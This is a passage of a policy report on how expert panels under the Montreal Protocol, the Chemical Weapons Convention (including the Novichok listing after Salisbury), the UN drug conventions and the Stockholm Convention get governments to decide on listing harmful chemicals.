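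In November 2025 governments negotiated a draft decision on feedstocks, and the Earth Negotiations Bulletin recorded the arguments. Supporters wanted countries to voluntarily supply more data, because emissions appeared to be much higher than assumed. The draft would not have restricted anything, but opponents objected to the extra reporting. One delegate asked what purpose the draft served, since the Protocol exempts feedstocks, and others doubted that feedstocks caused the higher emissions.

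The negotiators provisionally agreed to ask TEAP for an update in 2027, but only after deleting an invitation to countries to provide data on emissions from individual processes. They then disagreed over whether TEAP should model how feedstock emissions might affect the ozone layer in the future, and over halon-1301, which manufacturers use to make the insecticide fipronil. The supporters offered to drop the names and refer only to uses for which TEAP had calculated exceptionally high emission rates. The offer failed, and governments postponed the whole decision, including the provisionally agreed update.

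Some delegates said a decision would add little because the panels were already doing the work. TEAP does cover feedstocks in its yearly progress reports. But the panels had said they would welcome more guidance, and TEAP cannot require companies to supply the data that the deleted passage would have invited.

### Nitrous oxide

In July 2026, Lesotho made an equally modest request, asking TEAP and the Scientific Assessment Panel to assess nitrous oxide. It told the other governments that it did not necessarily expect a formal decision. It withdrew the proposal because the African countries needed to consult further among themselves, and said it hoped to bring it back at a later meeting. Lesotho had called nitrous oxide the last ozone-depleting substance outside the controls, but n-propyl bromide and halon-1202 are also uncontrolled.

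The debate continued after the withdrawal, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. Bahrain, supported by Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Kuwait and several others, argued that a new commitment could endanger work on existing ones. It added that many developing countries depend on agriculture, a major source of nitrous oxide, and that other treaties were better suited to dealing with the gas. Switzerland replied that nitrous oxide also has industrial uses, which could fall within the Protocol's scope. The European Union, the United Kingdom and South Africa joined Switzerland in welcoming future discussions.

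Russia was wrong to say there was no connection between nitrous oxide and atmospheric ozone, because the gas breaks down in the stratosphere into nitrogen oxides, which destroy ozone. Bahrain's objections are more serious. The Protocol has worked mainly by getting a limited number of manufacturers to switch to substitutes, and it has no comparable way to deal with millions of farmers spreading fertiliser. But Bahrain's objections are to controls, and Lesotho had asked only for an assessment, which might have shown how much governments could achieve by controlling industrial sources alone.

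The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA) had named both nitrous oxide and feedstock emissions as emerging threats in a briefing for the July meeting. In November 2026 governments met again in Kigali and adopted 22 decisions, but neither subject appears in the Ozone Secretariat's account of the negotiations. Governments did agree to restructure the medical and chemicals committee, which covers feedstocks. To save money, they also agreed to try shortening the next July working meeting from five days to four. Lesotho had raised nitrous oxide at the previous July meeting, and a shorter one will leave less time for matters governments are not already discussing.

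### Why governments did not act

Slow ratification cannot explain why governments listed bromochloromethane but not n-propyl bromide, since both came up in April 1997 and had the same amendment procedure. It also cannot explain the failures of 2025 and 2026, when governments were discussing requests for information, which would not have needed ratification.

Amendments are slow and take a lot of work, which may still have discouraged governments from starting one for a minor chemical. But governments can add a minor chemical to an amendment they are already negotiating. They did this in the 1999 Beijing Amendment, which also extended the controls on HCFCs. They could have done it again in the 2016 Kigali Amendment, but they added only HFCs.

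Small expected harm better explains why n-propyl bromide was not controlled. The 2002 estimates of its ozone-depleting potential ran from 0.0033 to 0.111, so emitting 10,000 tonnes might do as much damage as emitting anywhere from 33 to 1,110 tonnes of CFC-11. Bromochloromethane had a single value of 0.12, just above the top of that range. Given how uncertain the estimates for n-propyl bromide were, it was reasonable to ask for more information at first, but less so each time the request was repeated. The control list already included several chemicals with potentials below 0.0033, so a low value alone had not kept other chemicals off it.

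Halon-1202 is harder to judge. It depletes ozone strongly, but the harm also depends on how much escapes, and a few tonnes a year would do little damage. Governments may have decided that too little was in use to justify an amendment. If so, a short statement of that reason would have explained the lack of controls.

Reimann's team estimated a seven-year delay from feedstock emissions, more than twice the longest delay that scientists expect the illegal CFC-11 to cause over Antarctica. The two estimates rest on different scenarios, and the feedstock figure assumes that emissions continue at today's rate for decades. Even so, governments ordered an investigation into CFC-11 within months of the first published estimate but could not agree to request data about feedstocks. The likely reason is that the CFC-11 came from illegal production, which no government would defend, whereas feedstocks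 supply legal industries in many countries.

This suggests that cost matters more than the size of the harm. Governments openly brought up the cost of controlling nitrous oxide. A fund financed mainly by developed countries pays developing countries' extra costs of complying with the Protocol, so a new control would add to the demands on it. TEAP first estimated that the fund would need $1.28 billion to $1.76 billion for 2027–2029. In Kigali, governments settled on $695 million, down from $965 million for the previous three years. Both the countries that pay into the fund and those that draw on it therefore have reasons to avoid new commitments.

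Resistance from producers is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker. The European Commission's study argued that delay gives producers time to build a market, which gives them and their customers a reason to oppose controls. This fits n-propyl bromide, whose market grew quickly in the two years after the warning. With bromochloromethane, by contrast, governments had asked one another as early as 1998 to discourage production and marketing. But the study describes only the potential for resistance and gives no example of a company blocking a listing. The harm was also more certain for one chemical than for the other, so comparing them cannot show which difference mattered more. Resistance is also hard to separate from cost, because a government that objects to the expense of a control may be repeating what its manufacturers have told it.

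None of these explanations fits every case, but governments were always free to leave the matter undecided. They never formally refused to control n-propyl bromide or halon-1202, but asked for another report or moved on to other business. If they had been required to decide, they might still have refused to list n-propyl bromide, perhaps rightly, because the estimates ranged so widely. But they would have had to refuse in public, while the market for the solvent was still small.

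## The chemical weapons treaty's Scientific Advisory Board and the Novichok case

When a member state proposes a change to the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules of controlled chemicals, the treaty sets deadlines for the steps that follow, and governments must approve or reject the proposal. But the treaty's Scientific Advisory Board cannot propose changes. By 2011 the board was discussing reports of the Novichoks, a group of nerve agents mostly missing from the schedules. Governments added some of them only after someone used one in Salisbury, England, in 2018.

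The board could raise the matter without being asked, and the change became law for every member state within 20 months of being proposed. But the board could not see the gap clearly, and nobody was required to act on what it found.

### The board and whom it advises

According to the OPCW's *Terms of Reference of the Scientific Advisory Board* (2011), the board has 25 members. The Director-General appoints them from candidates governments put forward, and must distribute the places fairly among the world's regions. Members come from universities, research institutes, chemical companies and defence organisations. They serve as individuals, not as representatives of their governments, for up to two consecutive three-year terms. According to the UK government, one member who joined in January 2020 worked at Britain's defence laboratory and had been the senior scientific adviser for decontaminating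 Salisbury.

The board advises the Director-General, who advises governments. Governments act through the Conference of the States Parties, a yearly meeting open to all of them, and the Executive Council, a smaller group that meets more often. Any formal message from the board to a government has to go through the OPCW's Secretariat. The board deliberates in private and tries to reach consensus on its conclusions. If it can't, its report should reflect the minority views.

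The board writes a yearly report and, about every five years, a longer one on developments in science and technology for the conferences at which governments review the Convention. The Director-General can also set up a temporary working group on a single issue, with a deadline and a board member as chair. The board may comment on the group's report but must attach it unaltered to its own annual report. Past groups have covered verification, the analysis of biological toxins, and the convergence of chemistry and biology.

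The board has little money of its own. The decision in which governments set it up (OPCW, *Scientific Advisory Board*, 2004) requires the OPCW to pay travel and living costs for one meeting a year, and any other meeting must cost the organisation nothing. The OPCW's *Scientific Advisory Board* web page lists repeated appeals for donations to the board's trust fund.

### What the board may raise unasked

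The board's first function is to assess and report on relevant developments in science and technology, and it can do this without a request. The chair drafts the agenda in consultation with the Director-General, who can add items, and the board adopts it and may change it. The board therefore has a wider power to act on its own initiative than TEAP, which relies on standing requests from governments. Several of the board's other functions do require a request. For example, it assesses a verification method when the Director-General asks, and advises the Secretariat when the Secretariat asks.

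The OPCW terms are narrower on the schedules. They provide for advice on changes "originated by States Parties" and do not mention suggesting a change that no government has proposed. The board has done so anyway, presumably as part of its general duty to report on developments. It can only make suggestions, because Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention allows only member states to propose a change.

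### What the board knew before Salisbury

In December 2008 a former Soviet defence scientist published a book that described the Novichoks and claimed that some were more toxic than VX, one of the deadliest nerve agents on Schedule 1. The board discussed the claims in April 2011, under an agenda item on new toxic compounds. According to the OPCW's *Report of the Sixteenth Session of the Scientific Advisory Board* (2011), members stressed that the claims were unconfirmed and that the information had not been peer-reviewed.

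Some of the chemicals in the book belonged to a family already on Schedule 2, so governments had to declare them in amounts above one tonne. The board asked the Secretariat whether any government had ever declared one, and the Secretariat had no record of it. The other chemicals were on no schedule. Governments declare many of the plants that make unscheduled chemicals but do not have to name the chemicals. The board noted that the Secretariat could not tell from these declarations whether a plant was making an unscheduled Novichok.

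The ozone panels could make up for incomplete declarations with measurements taken far from the source, because CFC-11 and HFC-23 escape into the air. A few grams of nerve agent in a sealed container can't be detected that way, so the board had to rely on published work and what governments chose to tell it. In 2011 these sources did not give it enough information. It advised the OPCW to learn more about such chemicals and did not suggest adding any to the schedules.

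The board covered Novichoks again in its 2012 report for the coming review conference. Stefan Mogl, then its chair, summarised the conclusions for governments in the OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board on Developments in Science and Technology* (2013). The board had too little information to comment on whether they existed or what their properties were. Some outside observers wanted governments to revise the schedules, but the board did not recommend this. It emphasised that the Convention's general definition of a toxic chemical would cover anything somebody might use as a weapon.

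OPCW inspectors identify chemicals by comparing samples with a reference database. Mogl also described the board's concern that limiting the database to scheduled chemicals could prevent inspectors from detecting others. The board recommended preparing for a case in which there was evidence of a chemical attack but no scheduled chemical to be found, and such a case occurred five years later.

### Salisbury and the board's advice

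On 4 March 2018 somebody poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England. Kelle, who worked at the OPCW at the time, gives the fullest account of what followed. On 13 March the United Kingdom told the OPCW's Executive Council that Russia was "highly likely" to be implicated, which Russia denied. At Britain's request, the OPCW sent a team to collect its own samples. Independent laboratories analysed them and found the same chemical that Britain had reported, which was not on any of the treaty's schedules.

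Governments began discussing changes to the schedules before the board had given any advice. On 4 April Guatemala asked whether the attack might lead governments to use the Article XV procedure. Two weeks later Italy called for the Secretariat to involve the board, and Russia recommended that the Director-General draft the changes. Kelle observes that governments making such calls did not fully appreciate that at least one of them would have to submit a formal proposal.

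In May the Director-General asked governments for information on new types of nerve agent, and asked the board for advice. The board was to start from the chemicals it had discussed in 2011 and their close relatives. It delivered its advice two months later, on 3 July. Three days earlier the same chemical had poisoned people in Amesbury, near Salisbury, and one of them died.

The OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board at Its Twenty-Eighth Session* (2019) summarises the advice. The board had used public sources to identify several relevant families of chemicals, and knew of no established peaceful use for any of them. It found almost no technical information about them, least of all on toxicity. Much of its advice was about preparing inspectors and laboratories, for instance with protective equipment, medical treatment and reference data. The information needed for this was not in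 the open literature, so the board urged governments to give the Secretariat what they had, in a way that would not help anyone make the agents.

The board also recommended considering whether to change the schedules so that suitable restrictions and monitoring would apply. This advice did not itself trigger an update, and for the next 105 days no government submitted a proposal. Governments had never acted on a similar recommendation that TEAP's solvents committee made about n-propyl bromide in 1997, but on 16 October the United States, Canada and the Netherlands jointly proposed adding two families of chemicals to Schedule 1.

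### The Article XV procedure

Changing the main text of the Convention is very hard. A conference has to approve the amendment without a single vote against, and every government that voted for it then has to ratify it. The schedules are in an annex, for which the Chemical Weapons Convention provides an easier route:

1. A member state sends its proposal to the Director-General, who has 60 days to evaluate the consequences.
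2. The Executive Council has 90 days from receiving the proposal to recommend that governments adopt or reject it.
3. Governments then have 90 days to object. If none does, the recommendation stands, and there is no vote.
4. If any government objects, the Conference decides at its next session.
5. An approved change takes effect for every member state 180 days after the Director-General announces the approval, unless the Council recommends or the Conference decides on a different period.

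This resembles an opt-out procedure, except that an objection under Article XV holds up the change for everyone rather than exempting the government that objects. If the Conference then adopts the change, it binds the objector too. A single government cannot veto the change, because the Conference can decide by a two-thirds vote under Article VIII if it tries and fails to reach consensus.

If nobody objects, a proposal can become law in about a year (90 + 90 + 180 days), roughly as fast as an adjustment under the Montreal Protocol. Unlike an adjustment, Article XV also lets governments add new chemicals.

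Once a government has made a proposal, the Director-General has to evaluate it and the Council has to make a recommendation. Any one of the 193 member states can trigger this process, but the board can't.

### Two proposals and two objections

Russia submitted its own package of five proposals on 30 November 2018, six weeks after the joint proposal. For more than a year the two went through the procedure side by side:

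| Step | Time limit | Joint proposal | Russian package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submission | None | 16 October 2018 | 30 November 2018 |
| Director-General's evaluation | 60 days | 14 December 2018 | 29 January 2019 |
| Council's recommendation | 90 days | 14 January 2019: adopt | 25 February 2019: reject |
| Objection | 90 days after receipt of the recommendation | 9 April 2019, by Russia | 9 April 2019, by Burundi |
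| Conference's decision | Next session | 27 November 2019: adopted | 27 November 2019: adopted without one group |
| Entry into force | 180 days after notice | 7 June 2020 | 7 June 2020 |

The deadlines seem to have mattered. The Council made its recommendation on the joint proposal exactly 90 days after the three governments submitted it, and the Director-General took the full 60 days to evaluate the Russian package. The Montreal Protocol sets no such deadlines for considering new chemicals that its panels report.

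The main technical disagreement was over how many chemicals to cover. Kelle estimates that the two families in the joint proposal cover about 300 billion theoretically possible molecules, not counting some of the permitted variations. Russia's version of the same two families covered seven molecules. Russia argued that the wider families might include chemicals of fairly low toxicity and that adding only two families might not be enough.

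The Council rejected the Russian package largely because of one group of 14 chemicals, which, the Secretariat had found, did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1. It saw no obstacle to listing the rest, but Russia had submitted all five proposals together.

After the objections in April 2019, both proposals had to wait for the Conference in November. Several governments, including Syria, suggested that the board review them and work out a compromise. But only member states can submit a proposal under Article XV, according to the OPCW report, so a compromise from the board would have had no formal standing until a government adopted it. The governments negotiated directly instead. Russia dropped the disputed group, and the Conference adopted the joint proposal and the rest of the Russian package together, by consensus. According to the Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of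 Banned Chemicals*, Russia changed its position because the others accepted its additions.

Without any objection, the joint proposal would have passed in mid-April 2019 and could have taken effect that October. The changes took effect on 7 June 2020, according to the OPCW's *Consolidated Text of the Changes to Schedule 1* (2019), though Kelle gives 20 June. The objections delayed them by about eight months. No government had to ratify the changes, as the Director-General pointed out in the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General in Response to the Adoption of Two Decisions* (2019).

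It also helped that listing these chemicals placed almost no burden on industry. The Secretariat believed that none of them had industrial or commercial uses, and it expected little effect on companies' declarations. No government had farmers or manufacturers to protect, whereas many did when the Montreal Protocol's members discussed nitrous oxide and feedstocks. Article XV might work much less smoothly for a chemical that companies sell.

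### The agent used against Navalny

After Alexei Navalny was poisoned in August 2020, Germany, where he was being treated, asked the OPCW for help, and an OPCW team collected samples from him. The analysis found a nerve agent that closely resembled several of the newly listed chemicals but was not on the treaty's schedules, even though they covered hundreds of billions of molecules.

The agent was still illegal under the general prohibition, but the routine controls did not apply to it. A government would have had to make another proposal to close this second gap. Kelle cites two researchers, Stefano Costanzi and Gregory Koblentz, who were discussing further changes to the schedules by April 2021.

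Governments focused on who was responsible. In October 2021, the United Kingdom and 44 other member states formally asked Russia questions about the poisoning. Russia replied with a long set of documents that, in Kelle's judgement, did not address the questions. In November, 55 governments repeated the request for answers.

### Whether the board was right to wait

The board discussed the Novichoks seven years before the Salisbury attack and reported to governments that they might exist. Whether it should have done more depends on how good the evidence was and whether anyone was withholding better evidence from it.

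Published accounts disagreed about which chemicals were Novichoks, and many of those chemicals had no experimental data. Later events support the board's caution. The OPCW report notes that even after Salisbury, some new papers reached conclusions that did not fit what was known about the chemical used there. The 14 chemicals that Russia had to drop were among those that earlier publications had linked to the Novichok name, and Kelle reports that experts thought them unlikely to have been used against the Skripals. But the unverified literature also included chemicals in the families that governments eventually listed. An entry written in 2011 from public sources would probably have mixed the right chemicals with the wrong ones.

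Some governments seem to have known more than they had told the board. Britain named the type of agent within about a week of the attack. It also told the Council that Russia had failed for many years to declare weapons programmes dating from the 1970s. In July 2018 the board urged governments to share information, so its members presumably thought there was some to share. But British chemists may have identified the agent from the Salisbury samples alone, and none of this shows what any government knew in 2011.

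A government with such knowledge would have had reasons to keep quiet. Details of an unlisted nerve agent could help somebody make it, and sharing them could expose an intelligence source. The board's members do sign secrecy agreements, and only specially cleared staff may support meetings that deal with confidential information. But the board's 25 seats are spread across the world's regions, and a government might reasonably doubt that the members would keep a secret.

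Secrecy explains only part of the delay. In 2011 the board also noted reports from the 1980s of highly toxic carbamates, a different class of chemical with no connection to Salisbury. Russia's package included two families of carbamates, apparently the same ones, that had been publicly known since that decade. The Council found no obstacle to listing them once Russia asked, and governments added them to Schedule 1 in 2019. They had not been listed earlier because nobody had proposed it. This is the clearest evidence in the case that a known gap can stay open for a long time when a panel's findings do not trigger a proposal.

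The board was probably right not to recommend listing the Novichoks in 2011, but it could have pressed governments for information. It told the OPCW to learn more, and the obvious way to do that was to ask the member states. The earliest request to governments for information on new nerve agents on the OPCW web page is dated 2 May 2018. Governments might well have refused to answer an earlier request, but the board could then have reported that they had not answered.

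The board's reliance on the general prohibition in 2013 is harder to defend. It was right that a Novichok used as a weapon would be illegal, but a legal definition does not give inspectors reference data or require anyone to declare a stock. By 2018 the board itself was citing restrictions and monitoring as reasons to consider changing the schedules.

An earlier listing probably would not have prevented the Salisbury attack, because a government that was hiding a weapons programme would not have declared it. It would more likely have helped laboratories recognise the chemicals. After the change, the OPCW approved reference data on newly listed chemicals in March 2021 and March 2022, which made them easier to identify. Listing also makes it easier to judge a stock once it is discovered, because a government may hold a Schedule 1 chemical only for a few purposes and has to declare it. An undeclared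 stock therefore breaks the rules whatever the government says it is for.

### AI and chemicals outside the schedules

AI could make gaps like this more common and could also help the board find them. The Director-General set up a temporary working group on AI, which met three times in 2025 and published its report, the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in March 2026. The European Union and the United States paid for the group's work, and China hosted one of the meetings.

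The working group found that AI tools already speed up chemists' search for ways to make a molecule and can predict a chemical's properties, including its toxicity. It thought such tools could help the OPCW anticipate new chemicals of concern, including some that the schedules may not explicitly cover. The same tools could reduce the time and expertise needed to design a toxic chemical or modify a known one.

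The board was less worried in 2013, when drug companies were screening millions of compounds and some people feared they would come across new poisons. It concluded that the companies' databases posed no greater risk than the much smaller ones that existed before 1997, because laboratory screening may not show how toxic a chemical is in a living body. That objection still applies to some extent to computer predictions. In June 2019 board members discussed doubts about recent computer studies of new nerve agents, and recommended testing such methods on known agents before trusting their results on unknown ones. There was little published data on families like the Novichoks to check predictions against.

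AI may also make weapons work harder to notice. The working group expects automated laboratories, some of which people can operate remotely, to spread beyond advanced research. If a project needs fewer skilled chemists, some of the traditional signs of a weapons programme may disappear. The group suggested developing indicators of AI misuse and sharing them with governments. It also saw value in using AI to process governments' declarations and find inconsistencies. This could help with scheduled chemicals, but it could not identify an unscheduled chemical that nobody had to declare.

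Because the technology is changing quickly, the OPCW working group concluded that a single assessment would not be enough. Its first recommendation is that the OPCW keep monitoring AI through regular assessments by Secretariat staff, meetings of experts, focus groups of the board, or a combination. For automated laboratories, it recommended regular contact with the universities and companies that develop them, along with technical assessments and practical exercises. The board would take part directly only if the OPCW chose the focus groups. Focus groups that met outside the board's one funded session a year would probably need donors, as the working group did.

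## Panels whose recommendation obliges governments to decide

When TEAP's solvents committee asked governments in 1997 to consider n-propyl bromide urgently, no rule required them to answer. Two other treaty systems give expert findings a fixed place in the listing procedure. The World Health Organization (WHO) assesses drugs for two UN drug conventions, and the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee assesses long-lived toxic chemicals for the Stockholm Convention. Governments usually decide on these experts' recommendations, but the drug conventions do not quite require them to, and the Stockholm committee cannot start a review itself.

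### How WHO reviews a drug

The 1961 Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs mainly covers opioids, cocaine and cannabis, and the 1971 Convention on Psychotropic Substances covers many stimulants, hallucinogens and sedatives. Both list drugs in schedules, and governments must limit most uses of a scheduled drug to medicine and science.

Either a government or WHO can start the process. WHO is obliged, not just permitted, to do so when it has information that it believes may justify adding a drug, because both conventions say that it "shall notify" the UN Secretary-General in that case.

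WHO relies on its Expert Committee on Drug Dependence, whose members the Director-General chooses. Guidance from WHO (2010) sets out how a drug reaches the committee. WHO staff routinely collect data from scientific papers, health ministries, drug agencies and research institutes. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) also runs an early warning system that collects reports of new drugs from around the world. WHO staff, a committee member or an organisation attending the meeting can then propose a pre-review, in which the committee decides whether the evidence justifies a full study.

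The full study, called a critical review, covers the drug's chemistry, toxicity, medical uses, potential for dependence and illicit trade. WHO staff send health ministries a questionnaire, and two outside experts check the draft. A drug can skip the pre-review if a government has formally notified the UN about it, or if the UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs asks for a review. The same applies if WHO learns that the drug is being made clandestinely, poses an especially serious risk and has no recognised medical use.

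The committee first asks, under the 1961 convention, whether the drug is liable to similar abuse and similar ill effects as drugs already on the main schedules, or could readily be converted into one of them. If neither is true, it turns to the 1971 convention, which requires evidence that the drug causes dependence and affects the nervous system in certain ways, or that it resembles a scheduled drug in its abuse and ill effects. The committee must also find enough actual or likely abuse to make the drug a public health and social problem.

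### What the Commission may do with WHO's findings

The Commission on Narcotic Drugs, a body of 53 governments, makes the decision. Under the 1961 convention, it can accept or refuse WHO's recommendation but, with one small exception, cannot make a different change instead. Under WHO's guidance, the Commission should in principle accept the medical and scientific findings and refuse only on other grounds, such as administrative or social ones.

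The 1971 convention makes WHO's assessments "determinative as to medical and scientific matters", but the Commission may also weigh economic, social, legal and administrative factors, and it can choose a different schedule from the one WHO proposed. Adding a substance to the 1971 schedules requires the votes of 36 of the Commission's 53 members, while adding one to the 1961 schedules requires only a simple majority of those voting.

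Under both conventions, WHO "shall" send its findings to the Commission, which "may" then add the drug. Neither convention requires the Commission to vote or sets a deadline, so the trigger depends partly on the Commission's habit of putting WHO's recommendations on its agenda and normally voting on them at its next yearly session.

A government that dislikes the Commission's decision can ask the UN Economic and Social Council to review it, within 90 days under the 1961 convention or 180 days under the 1971 one. The Council can confirm, change or reverse the decision. The decision stays in force during the review, so an appeal doesn't delay it, whereas a single objection delayed the Novichok listing by about eight months.

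### Isotonitazepyne

Nitazenes are synthetic opioids, many of them stronger than fentanyl. CFSRE, an American forensic laboratory, reports in *N-Pyrrolidino Isotonitazene* (2024) that the drug-checking service CanTEST first identified the nitazene isotonitazepyne in September 2024, in a counterfeit oxycodone pill. UNODC has given both 2023 and 2024 as the year of the first report. CFSRE found the drug in October 2024 in a blood sample from a coroner in Ohio. *Post‐Mortem Identification and Toxicological Findings of Fluetonitazepyne and Isotonitazepyne* (Kriikku, Pelander and colleagues, 2025) describes a death in Finland in early 2025 in which the drug was found.

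WHO's committee reviewed the drug on 20–22 October 2025, and WHO sent its recommendation to the UN on 27 November, according to UNODC's *World Health Organization recommends three NPS for scheduling* (2026). The Commission voted in March 2026, and the vote was routine. According to a United Nations transcript, a WHO official presented the findings, nobody asked for a debate, and members voted 48 to 0, with Qatar abstaining. UNODC's *CND decisions on international control of two nitazenes enters into force* (2026) reports that the listing took effect on 29 May, the day the Secretary-General told governments about it.

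That is about 20 months from the first identification to a binding worldwide control. Most of that time passed before the committee met, and the control came only six months after WHO's letter. The Novichok listing also took about 20 months, counting only from the first formal proposal.

The committee did this with thin evidence. The US Food and Drug Administration's *International Drug Scheduling; Convention on Psychotropic Substances; Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs* (2026) reprints the committee's findings. Nobody had published a controlled study of whether the drug causes dependence, in animals or in people. The committee inferred that it would, because the drug acts on the same receptors as morphine and closely resembles a nitazene already on the schedules. Laboratories had also confirmed the drug in fatal and non-fatal overdoses, and found no other drug in some of them. The legal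 test is based on similarity, so the committee could reason from known drugs to a new one. The OPCW's board had no comparable test in 2011, when it had to assess unconfirmed reports about the Novichoks.

The recommendation also made governments take a position quickly. The FDA published its notice on 27 February and gave the public until 5 March to comment, and the Commission's session opened on 9 March. Fourteen EU countries had votes, and the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the position to be taken* (2025) called for them to vote together in favour. Laboratories had found the drug in nine EU countries, but the proposal confirmed controls in only two. EU law on drug trafficking defines a drug partly by reference to the UN schedules, so the listing also widened that law's scope.

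Other drugs have taken longer. At the same session, the Commission listed N-desethyl etonitazene, first reported to UNODC in 2021, and MDMB-FUBINACA, a synthetic cannabinoid first reported in 2015. Reports of MDMB-FUBINACA were few until 2024, when they rose roughly fourfold, so the eleven-year wait makes the process look slower than it was. WHO told the Commission that a simpler way of making the drug had caused the increase.

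Chemists can still make variants faster than the Commission can list them. Kriikku and colleagues found isotonitazepyne in one Finnish death but a close relative, fluetonitazepyne, in five. China told the Commission that it already controls nitazenes as a class. Even class-wide control may not be enough, because the ACMD (2025), which advises the British government on drugs, reported new nitazenes that fall outside the class-wide definition it had published the previous November. According to UNODC, WHO's committee had five more new substances on the agenda for its October 2026 meeting, three of them synthetic opioids.

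### Recommendations the Commission refused or put off

The Commission has been much less willing to follow WHO's recommendations on drugs with many users or strong political associations. In January 2019 WHO sent it a set of recommendations on cannabis. The Commission postponed the vote in March 2019 and again in March 2020, then voted in December 2020. It removed cannabis from Schedule IV of the 1961 convention, which is for especially harmful drugs with little medical value, by 27 votes to 25 with one abstention. Cannabis stayed in Schedule I, as WHO had advised. The Commission adopted none of the other recommendations, which included changes to the treatment of cannabis extracts and of preparations that are mostly cannabidiol.

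WHO's finding eventually led to a public vote, with a count of who was for and against, though it did not force governments to decide promptly. Governments have never held a comparable vote on n-propyl bromide or halon-1202.

China proposed listing ketamine under the 1971 convention, but WHO advised against it because many poorer countries depend on the drug as an anaesthetic. The Commission put off a decision in 2015, and ketamine remains off the schedules. At the March 2026 session, Kenya said ketamine misuse was rising and urged WHO to keep discussing it.

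### How WHO's committee can prevent a vote

The Commission can change the 1961 schedules only as WHO recommends, so governments have nothing to vote on when WHO recommends no change.

A review of coca leaf ended without a vote in 2026. A government had formally requested the review in 2023, hoping to take the leaf off Schedule I. *Coca Chronicles*, a critical account by Jelsma and Walsh published by the advocacy group WOLA, reports that the experts WHO hired to study the evidence found no meaningful harm to public health from the leaf itself. The committee kept it on the schedule anyway, reasoning that producers can easily turn it into cocaine. WHO (2026) said no vote was necessary because it had proposed no change.

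Jelsma and Walsh argue that the committee misread the treaty. In their view, "convertible" describes a chemical that can be turned into a different molecule, whereas producers only extract cocaine that is already in the leaf. They add that the committee's mandate and expertise are medical and scientific, while the question was legal. WHO replied that its lawyers had advised the committee, as had observers from UNODC and the International Narcotics Control Board, which monitors how governments apply the drug treaties.

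Their reading of "convertible" is plausible, but so is the committee's practical concern, since coca leaf is the raw material for a large illegal industry. Still, about a dozen experts settled a disputed legal question, and the governments that asked for the review could not put it to a vote. An expert body whose recommendation obliges governments to decide can also keep a matter off their agenda.

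### The Stockholm committee

The Stockholm Convention covers persistent organic pollutants, which are chemicals that break down slowly, build up in living things and travel long distances. Annex A lists the chemicals that governments must eliminate, and Annex B lists those they must restrict. Many of these chemicals have legal manufacturers and customers, so listing one is a harder test of governments' duty to decide than listing a street drug with no medical use.

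Article 8 sets out the procedure. Only a government can propose a chemical. The review committee, made up of 31 experts whom governments designate, then checks the proposal against the screening criteria in Annex D:

- **Persistence.** The chemical's half-life, the time in which half of it breaks down, is more than two months in water or six months in soil or sediment.
- **Build-up in living things.** Its concentration in aquatic animals is more than 5,000 times that in the surrounding water, or other data point to a similar tendency.
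- **Long-range transport.** Measurements have found it far from its sources, or its properties suggest it could get there, such as a half-life in air of more than two days.
- **Harm.** There is evidence that it harms people or the environment, or toxicity data suggest that it could.

The committee can accept other evidence of persistence or build-up when a chemical misses the numerical thresholds, and the convention requires it to apply the criteria flexibly. If the chemical passes, the committee writes a risk profile assessing whether long-range transport is likely to cause harm serious enough to warrant global action. Under Article 8, a lack of full scientific certainty must not stop a proposal at this point. The committee then writes a risk management evaluation, covering alternatives, costs and possible controls, and recommends whether governments should consider listing the chemical.

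The conference of all the parties "shall decide" whether to list the chemical, and must do so in a precautionary manner. The drug conventions impose no such duty to decide. If the committee twice sets aside a proposal at the screening stage, the government that made it can appeal to the conference, which may order the review to continue, whereas the supporters of coca reform had no such appeal.

### Chlorpyrifos and the chlorinated paraffins

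The European Union proposed chlorpyrifos, a widely used insecticide, in 2021. In January 2022 the committee agreed that chlorpyrifos met the screening criteria. The committee could not agree on the risk profile in September 2022 and adopted it in October 2023. It recommended listing in September 2024, and in May 2025 the conference added chlorpyrifos to Annex A, with exemptions for particular crops and pests. The process took about four years, partly because the committee meets once a year and the conference every two.

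The same conference listed medium-chain chlorinated paraffins, which manufacturers use in PVC and metal-cutting fluids. Britain had proposed them in 2021. Governments attached a long list of exemptions, so many existing uses can continue for years. These chemicals were a familiar kind of gap in the list, because industry had turned to them as substitutes for short-chain chlorinated paraffins. The European Union proposed listing the short-chain chemicals in 2006, but governments did so only in 2017. Most of that delay arose inside the committee, which took until 2015 to adopt a risk profile. The governments' duty to decide could not prevent this delay because it applies only after the experts have finished.

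Exemptions can weaken a listing badly, but the listing still has an effect. A country normally has to register for a specific exemption, which by default expires after five years unless the conference extends it, so companies know that the chemical is being phased out. Through 2025, the conference had eventually listed every chemical that the committee recommended, including some with large markets. Because governments have to decide, opponents of a listing argue mainly over its scope, whereas opponents under the Montreal Protocol could argue over whether to request more data.

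### Opting out

A government that does not respond is treated as consenting under an opt-out procedure but as refusing under ratification. Because governments are usually slow to act, this difference can matter more than the size of the majority.

The Stockholm Convention gives each party a year to reject a new listing. The listing then binds everyone else. But a party may declare, when it joins, that a new listing will bind it only once it ratifies that listing. China, India, Canada and Australia have done so, so the slower method still applies in some of the largest chemical markets.

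The 1961 drug convention has no opt-out, and the 1971 convention offers only a partial one. Within 180 days, a government can give notice that exceptional circumstances prevent it from applying all the controls on a newly listed drug. It must explain why and still apply a minimum set of controls. For a drug new to Schedule I, these include licences for manufacturers, prescriptions, trade controls and criminal penalties.

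The 2003 study for the European Commission found that governments rarely object to modifications under other environmental treaties. Objections from all parties to a treaty combined averaged "far less than one per modification". Governments usually had 90 days or six months to object.

This is good evidence that opt-outs do not usually leave many gaps in a treaty's coverage, but weaker evidence that they would work for an expensive control. The changes in the study included protected species and areas as well as chemicals, and treaties differ in what they cost their members, according to the study. Objections may also be rare because governments have already won the exemptions they wanted.

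### The four systems compared

| | WHO's drug committee | Stockholm committee | Montreal Protocol panels | OPCW Scientific Advisory Board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may start a listing | WHO or any party | Any party | Any party | Any member state |
| Must governments decide once the experts recommend? | Not under the treaties, but they normally vote | Yes | No | No, only once a member state proposes a change |
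| Who decides | Commission of 53 governments | Conference of all parties | Yearly meeting of all parties | Executive Council, or the Conference if anyone objects |
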